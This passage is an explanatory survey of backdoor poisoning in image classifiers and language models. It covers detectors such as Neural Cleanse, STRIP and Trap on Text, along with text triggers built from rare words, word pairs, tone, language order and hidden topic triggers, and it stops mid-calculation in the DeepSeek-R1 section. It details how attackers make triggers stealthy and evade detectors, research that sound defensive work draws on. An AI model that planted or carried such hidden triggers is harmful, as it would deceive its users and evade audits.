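Both methods assume that the poisoned images are a minority whose activations differ from those of the rest of the class. Mislabelled images usually meet this assumption, because the network has also learned to tell dogs from cats. Clean-label poisoning, which leaves the labels correct, can produce images that don't. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images of one class, 100 of them poisoned in this way. The test examined only the poisoned class, which a real defender would not know in advance. The detector flagged 135 images. For most of the pairs of classes tested, none of the 135 was poisoned, and in the best case they included almost half of the poisoned images. Choosing 135 images at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones on average.

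Images with faint triggers can also be hard to tell from clean ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, images with a single-pixel trigger do not separate well from clean CIFAR-10 images, which is consistent with the 57 poisoned planes that spectral signatures missed. Abbasi and colleagues describe SPECTRE, a 2021 successor to spectral signatures. It estimates how clean representations vary and rescales the representations so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction, which makes a weak signature easier to detect.

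Activation clustering has also failed to detect backdoors that arise in models trained on clean data, where some patterns act like triggers even though nobody planted them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained these patterns. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

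### DBOM

Spectral signatures and activation clustering require the defender to train a network on data that may be poisoned. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger–Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) describes DBOM, a system that checks each image before training begins. DBOM labels both the trigger and the object in a picture, for example "square patch, stop sign" or "clean, yield sign".

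DBOM uses CLIP, an existing model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, giving a picture and its description similar lists. DBOM compares an image with 20 learned reference patterns and selects the two closest, one meant to represent the trigger and the other the object. During training, a penalty discourages the two from resembling each other. DBOM also builds a short text description of each possible trigger-object pair, adjusts the wording to the image, and chooses the pair whose description matches the image best. Because it learns triggers and objects separately, it can recognise a square patch on a yield sign after seeing the patch only on stop signs.

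The researchers tested DBOM on CIFAR-10 and on a German collection of images of 43 kinds of traffic sign. They used six known triggers, including squares, a watermark and two kinds of faint noise. With 5% to 15% of the traffic-sign images poisoned, DBOM found more than 97% of the poisoned images. Its F1 score, which also accounts for how many flagged images were really poisoned, was near 98%. Two older filters, Deep k-NN and HOLMES, flagged almost no clean images but typically found 75% to 80% of the poisoned ones. DBOM took 10.7 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card, so a million images would take about three hours.

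These results depend on a library of known triggers. DBOM was trained on examples of all six, so its detection rate can't be compared with that of spectral signatures, which uses no prior knowledge of what the trigger looks like. Stein and his co-authors did not test DBOM on triggers outside the library. They suggest adding new triggers as these become known, but someone must first discover them by another method. DBOM also relies on CLIP's image encoder, so it may miss patterns that the encoder does not capture.

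### Trigger inversion

A defender who has the weights but no training data can try trigger inversion, reconstructing a trigger by searching for the input change that produces a suspect output. In the poisoned animal classifier, adding a small square to any picture makes the model label it "cat". Making the model label every picture "horse" should take a much larger change, because nobody planted a trigger for that label.

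Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, a different group from the one that designed the frequency ripple, turned this idea into a test. They describe a possible trigger by a mask m and a pattern p. The mask gives each pixel its own strength, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully covered), and the formula is otherwise that of an overlay:

x′ = (1 − m)x + m p

For each class y, a program searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

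Σ ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ|m|

The sum runs over a set of clean images, and ℓ is again the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer. The sum is small only if the model f assigns nearly all the altered images to class y. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so a solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels has a size of 16. λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Like training, the search proceeds in small steps, but it changes the mask and pattern instead of the model's weights. Wang and his co-authors adjusted λ during the search so that the resulting trigger worked on more than 99% of the images.

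The defender runs the search once per class and checks whether any mask is unusually small. Suppose ten classes give sizes of 90, 95, 100, 102, 105, 98, 110, 93, 101 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from it are 9, 4, 1, 3, 6, 1, 11, 6, 2 and 79, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. The last class then scores

79 / (1.4826 × 5) ≈ 10.7

A score above 2 counts as suspicious if the mask is smaller than the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. No other class in the example scores above 1.5. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only about 2.9, because its own small mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

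In the original tests, all six poisoned models scored above 3, and all six clean models scored below 2. Four of the poisoned models had a square trigger covering about 1% of the image, and two had triggers covering 7%. The search often found a pattern smaller than the real trigger. For the traffic-sign model, it reconstructed a patch of size 14.7 in the same place as the original, which had size 16. For a face recognition model with a trigger of size 3,481, it found one of size 311 in a different part of the image. A defender can use such a pattern to detect the backdoor, but not to learn what the attacker's trigger looks like.

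The test also raised false alarms. In a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the true target and 23 others. That is close to the number expected from the threshold, since roughly 2.3% of values on a bell curve lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, which would be 29 of the 1,282 clean classes. The more classes a model has, the more false alarms the defender should expect and the longer the search takes. It took 5.2 hours for this model, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped early for the classes that seemed least suspicious.

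### Triggers that defeat the search

The test assumes that the trigger is small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square on 32 by 32 pixel traffic signs, detection failed beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, because the mask for the target class was then about as large as the masks for clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for faces. The face dataset had 1,283 classes, and turning every picture into any one clean class took a larger change.

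An overlay can have a large mask even if it is hard to see. An overlay that covers a whole 32 by 32 image at a strength of 0.2 has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205. A solid 14 by 14 pixel patch has a mask size of 196, so the overlay is past the point where detection failed on traffic signs, although the search may find a smaller pattern that works as well.

The outlier test also assumes that few classes are targets. Once more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own trigger, small masks were no longer unusual and the test became unreliable. The search still reconstructed the triggers, so a person who looked at the masks could have noticed them. When nine squares all led to the same class, one run of the search found only one of them. The researchers then retrained the model to ignore each trigger they found, and after three rounds of searching and retraining, each of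 the nine squares worked less than 5% of the time.

A trigger that works only on some classes breaks another assumption. If the yellow square turns dogs into cats but doesn't affect horses, no small change turns every picture into "cat". The defender can instead search for a trigger for each pair of original and target classes, which worked in a test on handwritten digits. But with 43 classes, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

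A mask and a pattern describe the same change to every image, so they cannot represent warps, which move parts of the image, or noise that varies with the picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels and so fail to detect models whose trigger is a change of style, such as altering the look of the whole photograph.

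### STRIP

A defender who can only send images to a model and read its output probabilities can check each image as it arrives. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu et al., 2019) blends the incoming image with many other images and measures how certain the model remains. Blending a photograph of a dog with one of a horse or an owl makes the classifier uncertain. If the dog photograph contains the trigger, such as a yellow square in the corner, a poisoned classifier still outputs "cat" with high confidence.

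The method measures confidence by output entropy, which shows how spread out a model's probabilities are over its possible outputs. If pᵢ is the probability of class i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 0 when the model assigns all its probability to one class, 1 when it splits the probability equally between two, and 3.32 when it splits the probability equally among ten. STRIP averages H over all the blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold.

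The defender can set the threshold without having seen a trigger. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Assuming a normal distribution, Gao and his co-authors set the threshold at 0.28, so that about 1% of clean images would fall below it. At this false positive rate, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. In the other four tests, at the same rate, it missed 1.85% of triggered images on handwritten digits with a small square trigger, and none on handwritten digits with a large heart-shaped trigger, on traffic signs, or on CIFAR-10 with a second trigger. For traffic signs, ten blends per image were enough, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed for ordinary classification.

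STRIP works without assuming that the trigger is small. It perfectly separated clean images from images with a Hello Kitty overlay across the whole picture, a kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse has trouble with. It also detected a patch that was 90% transparent, missing 0.10% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

STRIP assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger that turned seven kinds of object into "horse" 98.2% of the time but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. With such a trigger, blending a triggered cat with a truck can weaken the backdoor's effect on the output. Triggered images still tended to have lower entropy, but the researchers concluded that STRIP is not effective here, because a defender has no triggered examples to use in setting the entropy threshold.

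*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports a small test in which STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images. The attackers had changed the network's design so that it responded to an invisible trigger. The entropies of the triggered images looked much like those of the same images without the trigger.

An attacker can also train the model to evade the test. Gao and colleagues blended triggered images with clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time on unblended images, but blending now made the model's predictions as uncertain for triggered images as for clean ones. But the entropy for clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A defender who knew what entropies to expect could have told that something was wrong with the model,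 but not which inputs contained the trigger.

Abbasi and colleagues describe other ways to check inputs. SentiNet finds the part of an image that most influences the output and pastes it onto other images to see whether their predicted class changes too. This works best for a compact patch, since a large region would cover most of the other image. Februus cuts out the suspicious part and fills in the gap. TeCo degrades the image, for example by blurring it, and looks for inconsistent changes in the predicted label. It needs only that label, so it can work where a service does not reveal the probabilities that STRIP requires.

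### Trap on Text for vision-language models

A vision-language model answers a question about a picture, so a defender can look for a trigger by changing the question instead of the image. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector called Trap on Text, which is based on two observations about poisoned models. When a trigger appears in the picture, the answer hardly depends on the question, and the model remains unusually confident even if the question no longer makes sense. In a poisoned LLaVA model, the researchers found that a triggered picture shifted the model's attention from the text to the image.

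For each input, Trap on Text keeps the picture and replaces every token of the question with a random one. It then compares the answer to the original question, a, with the answer to the scrambled one, b. If the two have no phrase of a certain minimum length in common, it treats the input as clean. If they do, it calculates

gap = |H(a) − H(b)|

where H is the output entropy averaged over the tokens of an answer. A clean model usually becomes less certain when the question turns to nonsense, so the gap is large. The detector flags the input if the gap is below a threshold. Suppose the planted answer is "I can't answer this question". A poisoned model that sees the trigger gives this answer confidently both times.

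The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on two sets of questions about pictures. They poisoned 10% of the data with a patch or an overlay. Trap on Text reduced the attack success rates from between 91% and 100% to between 0% and 0.3%. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The other three defences try to remove the trigger by processing the picture, for example by adding noise and reconstructing the image.

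| Defence | Patch: attack success rate | Patch: clean accuracy | Overlay: attack success rate | Overlay: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.66% | 90.23% | 99.70% | 89.89% |
| DiffPure | 78.08% | 81.71% | 77.24% | 82.85% |
| ZIP | 69.26% | 76.75% | 91.12% | 87.11% |
| SampDetox | 90.62% | 83.59% | 95.93% | 82.45% |
| Trap on Text | 0.00% | 90.22% | 0.00% | 89.89% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, which suggests the detector rarely flagged clean inputs that the model answered correctly. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 4.77% of the time with the patch and 1.67% with the overlay.

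Rong and colleagues also tried two ways of evading the detector. They first trained the model to choose among differently worded refusals, so that the two answers might share no phrase. This attack succeeded 3.78% of the time with the patch and 4.54% with the overlay. They then combined the image trigger with an unrelated word in the question, such as "banana". Trap on Text reduced this attack's success rate from 32.02% to 4.46% with the patch, and from 21.76% to 0.69% with the overlay.

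The combined trigger is a weak test of the detector, because the attack mostly failed even without a defence. If a backdoor needs the word, scrambling the question removes that word, and the second answer should be normal. The two answers would then differ, and the detector would treat the input as clean. A backdoor could realistically evade detection this way, since the models in *BackdoorVLM* that learned a patch and a text trigger together never responded to the patch alone.

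The main results also cover only one target behaviour, a fixed refusal unrelated to the question. A poisoned model that calls a dog a cat but otherwise answers the question might well change its answer when the question changes, so Trap on Text could miss it. The method could also raise a false alarm on a clean model when the user asks only for a description of the picture, since the model may describe it in similar words even after the request turns to nonsense. The researchers tested neither case, nor did they test warps, frequency patterns or image-specific noise. Trap on Text also needs the probability of each token and a second answer to every query, so it suits the company running the model better than a customer who sees only the text.

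## Text triggers made of rare words, word combinations and style

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more, and the tokenizer replaces each one with its number in that vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or invented word may become several. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights.

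An attacker can't make a token fainter, as they can a pixel pattern, because a token is either in the text or not. Designers of text triggers have instead hidden them by using ordinary words or by changing a text's grammar, tone or language.

### Rare words

Suppose an attacker adds the meaningless word "cf" to 100 negative film reviews and labels them all "positive". If no other review contains "cf", a rule linking it to "positive" would not raise the loss on clean examples, as with the yellow square in the animal photographs. If the attacker instead chose "film", and 3,000 clean reviews contained that word, half of them negative, the same rule would raise the loss on the 1,500 negative ones, so training would mostly suppress it.

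Changing a rare word's embedding also has little effect on other inputs, because few of them contain the word. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe earlier attacks that planted a backdoor by changing the embedding of a single trigger token.

*CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the first well-known attack of this type on pretrained language models to 2020. That attack used rare tokens such as "bb" and "cf" as triggers. According to *BadNL* (2020), a good trigger should be easy for a model to learn, seldom appear in clean text, and go unnoticed by people. The last two requirements conflict, because a word that seldom appears in clean text looks odd in a sentence.

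A single rare word can also work less well on harder tasks. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, on sets of 4,000 examples, 5% of which contained the rare word "cf". The attack success rate was 100% when the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, 75% when it predicted star ratings, and 67% when it answered questions about a passage.

### Combinations of ordinary words

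Ordinary words attract less attention than rare ones, but users can activate the trigger by accident. Requiring two words makes this less likely. If "instantly" appears in one of every 500 prompts and "frankly" in one of every 1,000, independently of each other, both appear in one of every 500,000. Related words occur together more often than this. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) used trigger words from the same subject area, and accidental activation fell from 0.8–1.2% with one word to 0.2–0.3% with two.

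Poisoned examples that always contain both words do not teach the model that it needs both. Three rules fit these examples equally well: respond to the first word, respond to the second, or respond only to the pair. Attackers therefore add negative examples, which contain only some of the words and keep their correct output. If N(x) is the input x with an incomplete trigger added, the loss gains a third sum:

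L(w) = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), t) + Σ ℓ(f(N(x)), y)

A model can keep all three sums low by giving each word too little influence to trigger the target alone. For example, if each word adds 3 to the target's score and the model chooses the target once that score reaches 5, it takes two words to trigger it.

*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an early design of this type, called SOS. The trigger has n words, and each negative example contains n − 1 of them. To cover every incomplete set, an attacker would need 2ⁿ − 2 kinds of negative example, which is 2 for two words, 6 for three and 30 for five.

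Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put one trigger word in the instruction and another in the text to be classified by emotion. The target output was "joy". At first, their negative examples contained only one of the two words, but the model still output "joy" when both words were in the same part of the prompt. They then added three kinds of negative example with both words in the wrong places, which made five negative examples for each example with the correct trigger.

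In GPT-J-6B, a model with about 6 billion parameters, the instruction word alone produced "joy" much more often when the training data had fewer negative examples. With correct triggers in 1% of the data, the attack success rate was 81.50%, but the instruction word alone produced "joy" in 32.94% of cases. With correct triggers in 3% of the data and three times as many negative examples, the attack success rate rose to 96.17% and the rate for the instruction word alone fell to 3.44%. When the researchers kept the 3% but halved the negative examples, the instruction word alone produced "joy" in 35.11% of cases.

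Huang and colleagues' attacker trains the whole model and then publishes it, so adding five negative examples for every positive one is easy. It would be a serious burden for someone who can only slip a few examples into another developer's data. Larger models tended to need more poisoned data. LLaMA-7B learned the trigger reliably at a poisoning rate of 3%, while the 13-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions needed about 5% and 10%. The results were erratic, however. The attack's success rate on the largest model was 96.53% at 3% but only 50.27% at 5%.

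*MetaBackdoor* (2026) applies the same method to a trigger that combines "cf" with a minimum prompt length, training on all four combinations of the two conditions.

### Sentence structure, style and emotional tone

A trigger can be a sentence structure rather than a particular word. For example, it can be a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause, as in "When the film ended, the audience cheered." The attacker rewrites the poisoned examples to fit the structure, which isn't always possible. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the review "Love it. Going to order another one." It has no subject, so it is hard to rewrite to fit a structure that requires one.

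Style triggers can distort a text's meaning instead. In biblical style, the same review became "My soul is full of love, and I love it", which leaves out the second order. This style worked less reliably than a rare word in most of Zheng and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B. Its success rates were 84.5% on film reviews, 78.5% on star ratings and 56% on questions.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had much better results with emotional tone in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*. They used a language model to rewrite neutral instructions in a hostile, cold, excited or humble tone without changing the task. For instance, a request to correct a sentence became a shouted demand with swearing. They poisoned about 1% of the fine-tuning data, or 364 examples for the instruction-following task. The attack success rate was between 98.25% and 100% across four open-weight models and three tasks.

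The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. These results all come from the same model, data and training method, unlike the image results compared earlier.

| Trigger | Classifying news | Classifying questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 88.65% | 100% | 1.00% |
| Two ordinary words | 96.70% | 97.60% | 89.95% |
| Sentence structure, two versions | 99.30% and 99.35% | 95.40% and 97.60% | 99.05% and 98.75% |
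| Emotional tone | 100% | 100% | 99.55% |

In the last column, the model had to write something very close to a sentence the attacker chose. The rare word failed there, but rare strings can control longer outputs, since Souly and colleagues' models reliably wrote gibberish after a single such string.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to recognize emotional tone or only its visible signs, by adding capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji to 500 neutral instructions. Averaged over the four models, capitals triggered the backdoor 3.4% of the time, punctuation 5.8%, emoji 31.0%, and all three together 45.3%. Full emotional rewrites triggered it 98.4% of the time, and 93.1% after the researchers removed these surface features. In a separate test of 200 instructions, emotional versions triggered it between 93% and 99% of the time, but never did after they were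 rewritten to remove the emotion.

The figure of 45.3% contradicts the paper's conclusion that surface features alone cannot trigger the backdoor. Tone is clearly the main cue, but emoji are also a strong one. An angry customer would presumably set off a backdoor tied to a hostile tone by accident, and tests on neutral instructions don't measure how often this would happen.

### Mixed languages

Zheng and colleagues' own trigger is the order of languages in a prompt. They split a text into three segments and translated them so that the prompt ran from Chinese to English to German. The attack succeeded every time on all three tasks with Llama-3-8B, and between 91% and 100% of the time with two other models.

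The trigger worked regardless of the exact wording. When the researchers used a different translation program, the success rate stayed at 100%. When they replaced one of the languages, removed one or swapped two, it dropped to 0%. For the two multilingual tasks, the clean training examples were in only one of the three languages, so the model learned to require the right order without negative examples in the wrong order.

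### What happens inside the model

At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the result. Each number usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so inspecting the numbers one by one reveals little.

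A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates such a list into more interpretable parts, called features. It approximates the list x as

x̂ = b + Σ hⱼ dⱼ

where b is a fixed starting point, dⱼ is the direction belonging to feature j, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes most of the hⱼ to zero, so that a few active features out of many thousands describe each token. Researchers can then set one feature to zero, rebuild the list and see how the model's output changes.

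Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used this technique on two English-French models called Gaperon, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted harmless triggers in them. After "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" the models continue an English text in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" in German. Earlier work on the larger model found that attention in the early layers combines the French trigger's words at its last token, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, and the final MLP turns it into French words.

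The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. About halfway through the larger model, they found features that separated the two groups perfectly in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Only those in the residual stream had much effect on the behaviour. Setting a group of them to zero reduced the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82% to 3%, and in German from 92% to 0%. One attention feature identified the French trigger without error, but removing the selected attention features did not reduce the French output.

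Activating a feature artificially is a stricter test. One French feature made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French, but the features that responded to the German trigger almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a different feature, from an autoencoder trained without any trigger text, made the model continue 93% of ordinary prompts in German.

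The clearest results came from autoencoders whose training data contained the triggers in about 1% of examples, so the researchers had to know the triggers already, which an auditor usually would not. With autoencoders trained on trigger-free text, removing features from a later layer still lowered the French share from 75% to 39% and the German share from 92% to 39%, but the researchers used triggered prompts to choose those features and measure the effect.

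### How exact a trigger has to be

Many backdoors respond to strings similar to their trigger as well as to the trigger itself. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, fine-tuned two chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then tested the trigger at different positions in the prompt and replaced it with other strings, using 50 requests for each test. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of requests at the start of the prompt, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end. "Magic" alone worked on 36%, and "gic" on 32%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "BadMagic" worked on 50% and "gic" on 6%.

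These results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that a trigger's exact wording and position hardly matter. All the alternative strings were pieces of the original trigger, so the test shows that fragments can work but does not cover unrelated words. In Llama-2, the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests when placed at the start of the prompt but on only 18% when placed at the end. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 66% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. The comparison gives no rate for requests without a trigger, so some of the apparent effect of "gic" could come from the model refusing less often in general.

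In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to misclassify texts containing "James Bond". An unrelated name, used as a baseline, led to the target label about 20% of the time through ordinary error. The full trigger produced that label 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%. Reversing the two words made the trigger much weaker. Inserting one word between them lowered the rate to 74.28%, and inserting 20 tokens lowered it to 43.72%, about the same as for one word alone.

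Fogel and colleagues found that a six-token trigger depended more strictly on token order in a model with only 14 million parameters. The full trigger worked 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens 79.75%, but the same tokens in reverse or shuffled order worked at most 0.12% of the time. The model's design partly explains this. It uses short runs of consecutive tokens to look up entries in a memory table. The attackers had altered the entries for the trigger, and a different order retrieves different entries.

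How closely text must match the trigger also depends on which trigger the attacker chooses. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a trigger that cited an RFC, a type of document that defines internet standards, and found that the backdoor also responded to other citations of official-looking sources. A second backdoor, planted in the same way, responded only to its trigger and close variants. Attackers can also make a backdoor stricter by adding negative examples. In Huang and colleagues' LLaMA-7B model, incomplete or misplaced triggers produced "joy" in at most 2.06% of cases. An unpoisoned model gave that answer in up to 2.97%, so these activations were no more frequent than ordinary errors.

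### Several triggers in one model

One model can carry several backdoors. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained models on three triggers together, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", each in 150 examples, or about 3% of the training data. Each trigger's success rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of its rate in a model trained on that trigger alone, and errors on other texts did not increase. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) put eight backdoors into one model, each with its own trigger of three random words and its own behaviour, such as writing in capitals or switching to German.

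Triggers that lead to the same output can reinforce each other if their embeddings are similar. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained the Llama model on "James Bond" and close neighbours such as "Jim Bar", the success rate for "James" alone rose from 42.73% to 70.90%. "James" and "Bond" together activated the backdoor 86.43% of the time, even with 20 tokens between them. The model appears to have learned a region of similar names instead of separate phrases, so the backdoor responds to many inputs the attacker never used.

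The researchers then tried to remove these backdoors by resetting parts of the network to their original weights and retraining them on clean data. Resetting and retraining only the embeddings lowered the average success rate from 90.29% to 86.61%. Doing the same to the MLPs in every layer lowered it to 26.81%, not far above the ordinary error rate, which suggests that the MLPs stored most of the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues' finding that MLP features had little control does not contradict this result, because they removed features from the output of one layer at a time.

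### The size of the search

If a trigger consists of n tokens in a fixed order and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible triggers is 50,000ⁿ:

| Length | Possible triggers | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | about 4,000 years |

The speed is only an illustration, and a real test would need several prompts for each candidate and a way to recognise the target behaviour. Trigger inversion on images avoids trying every possibility by changing pixel values a little at a time. Text can't be changed gradually in this way, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog".

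A backdoor that responds to part of its trigger is much easier to find. An auditor could test all 50,000 tokens, keep the one with the strongest effect, then search for a second and a third to add to it. If each step revealed a clear effect, this would take 150,000 tests instead of 125 trillion. "James" alone roughly doubled the rate of the target label, which is enough to notice. Microsoft has also reported that partial triggers can work.

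Negative examples remove this clue. In Huang and colleagues' LLaMA-7B model, the two trigger words produced "joy" in 1.30% and 1.70% of cases when used alone, compared with 2.29% and 2.41% in an unpoisoned model. An auditor who tested single words would see nothing unusual, so they would have to test pairs. If a backdoor responds to tone or to a particular order of languages, the auditor has no list of tokens to test.

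## Names, topics and geopolitical phrases as triggers

Semantic triggers depend on what a text is about, not on its exact wording. If the trigger is the topic of Joe Biden, a question about his health care plan activates it, and a question that mentions "the 46th president" without naming him may do so too. Users supply such triggers in ordinary requests without knowing it, and the prompt contains no unusual string for a filter to catch.

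Semantic triggers are also harder to confirm than a string like "BadMagic", because models learn attitudes to people and places from ordinary training data. A model can therefore behave differently on a topic even if no one planted a trigger. An auditor who finds such a difference has to work out whether it is real and, if so, where it came from.

### Virtual prompt injection

An early example comes from Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. Write X for the set of requests that fit the chosen topic and p for an instruction the attacker would like to add to them. The poisoned model M should then behave as follows:

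M(x) = the normal response to x with p added, if x belongs to X

M(x) = the normal response to x, otherwise

If the virtual instruction p is "Describe Joe Biden negatively", the model answers questions about Biden as if the user had also typed that sentence. The instruction is "virtual" because it never appears in the prompt, and the model has instead learned its effect from poisoned examples.

The researchers used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 requests and answers, and replaced 520 of these examples (1%) with poisoned ones. They then asked 200 new questions on each topic and had another language model rate the sentiment of the answers. The table gives the share of answers with the sentiment the attacker wanted. The middle column gives the results for a clean model with the instruction added openly to its prompts.

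| Topic and chosen sentiment | Clean model | Clean model, open instruction | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73.0% |

These rates are lower than those of most backdoors that produce a fixed label, partly because some questions, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, leave no room for an opinion. The stronger model that wrote the poisoned answers was negative about Biden only 44.0% of the time when told to be, so the poisoned model had roughly reached the upper limit. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was the hardest topic to shift because the pretraining data contained so much discussion of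 it.

Far fewer examples also had an effect. With 52 poisoned examples, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were.

The backdoor mostly stayed within its topic. In another test, the hidden instruction was to insert a harmless print statement into any Python program. The statement appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems but only 3.0% of answers to Java problems. Answers to general requests scored 5.0 out of 10 for quality, compared with 5.1 for the clean model. On questions about Biden the score fell from 7.3 to 5.3, but a tester would have to check that topic to notice. Even a tester who read those answers might miss the bias, which the researchers found hard to identify without checking outside sources.

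The training data was easier to check because each poisoned example pairs a neutral request with a slanted answer that fits it poorly. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example and removed those with low scores, which eliminated most of the poisoned ones in most tests. After filtering, negative answers about Biden and OpenAI fell to about the level of a clean model, but the filter worked less well for abortion and for positive answers about Biden. Asking the poisoned model to avoid bias had almost no effect on sentiment.

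### Poisoned examples that never contain the name

Yan and colleagues' poisoned examples were all about the target topic, so a developer worried about one politician could look for them by searching the data for his name. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) plants backdoors that such a search would miss. Its poisoned examples are fluent sentences without the trigger name, chosen because training on them changes the weights much as training on sentences with the name would. Dao and colleagues use a similar idea in their image attack, where the training pictures never show the trigger object.

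The researchers tried 20 triggers, including "James Bond", "Albert Einstein" and "dear reviewers", on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models classified texts as positive or negative, or as offensive or not. Each training set contained 50 poisoned examples, which made up 0.07% of the larger set and 0.38% of the smaller. When the examples openly contained the name, the attack success rate was above 90%, but applying several data filters before training reduced it to between 0% and 47.7%. When the name was hidden, the rate ranged from 78.7% to more than 99% without filters, and from 56.7% to more than 99% with them. For "James Bond", 37 of the 50 hidden examples passed the filters. Only three passed when the researchers optimised the sentences for effect and fluency but did not require them to leave out the name.

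The attacker needs to know the target model's tokenizer, and the poisoned examples work only on models that use it. Xue and colleagues tested classification but not free-form writing, and they left out defences that alter a model after training. Hiding the name in the training data does not hide it when the model is used, so an auditor who already suspects "James Bond" can put the name into test prompts and compare the results.

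### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves. In November 2025 the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported what looked like a semantic trigger in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model that nobody was known to have poisoned. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the open-weight model, which has 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

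The company wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It put the suspected triggers in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which a language model reads before the user's message. The basic system prompt described an assistant that generates code, and CrowdStrike added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of the phrases had any bearing on the tasks. There were 121 wordings, and each model received every task under every wording five times, which makes

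50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model

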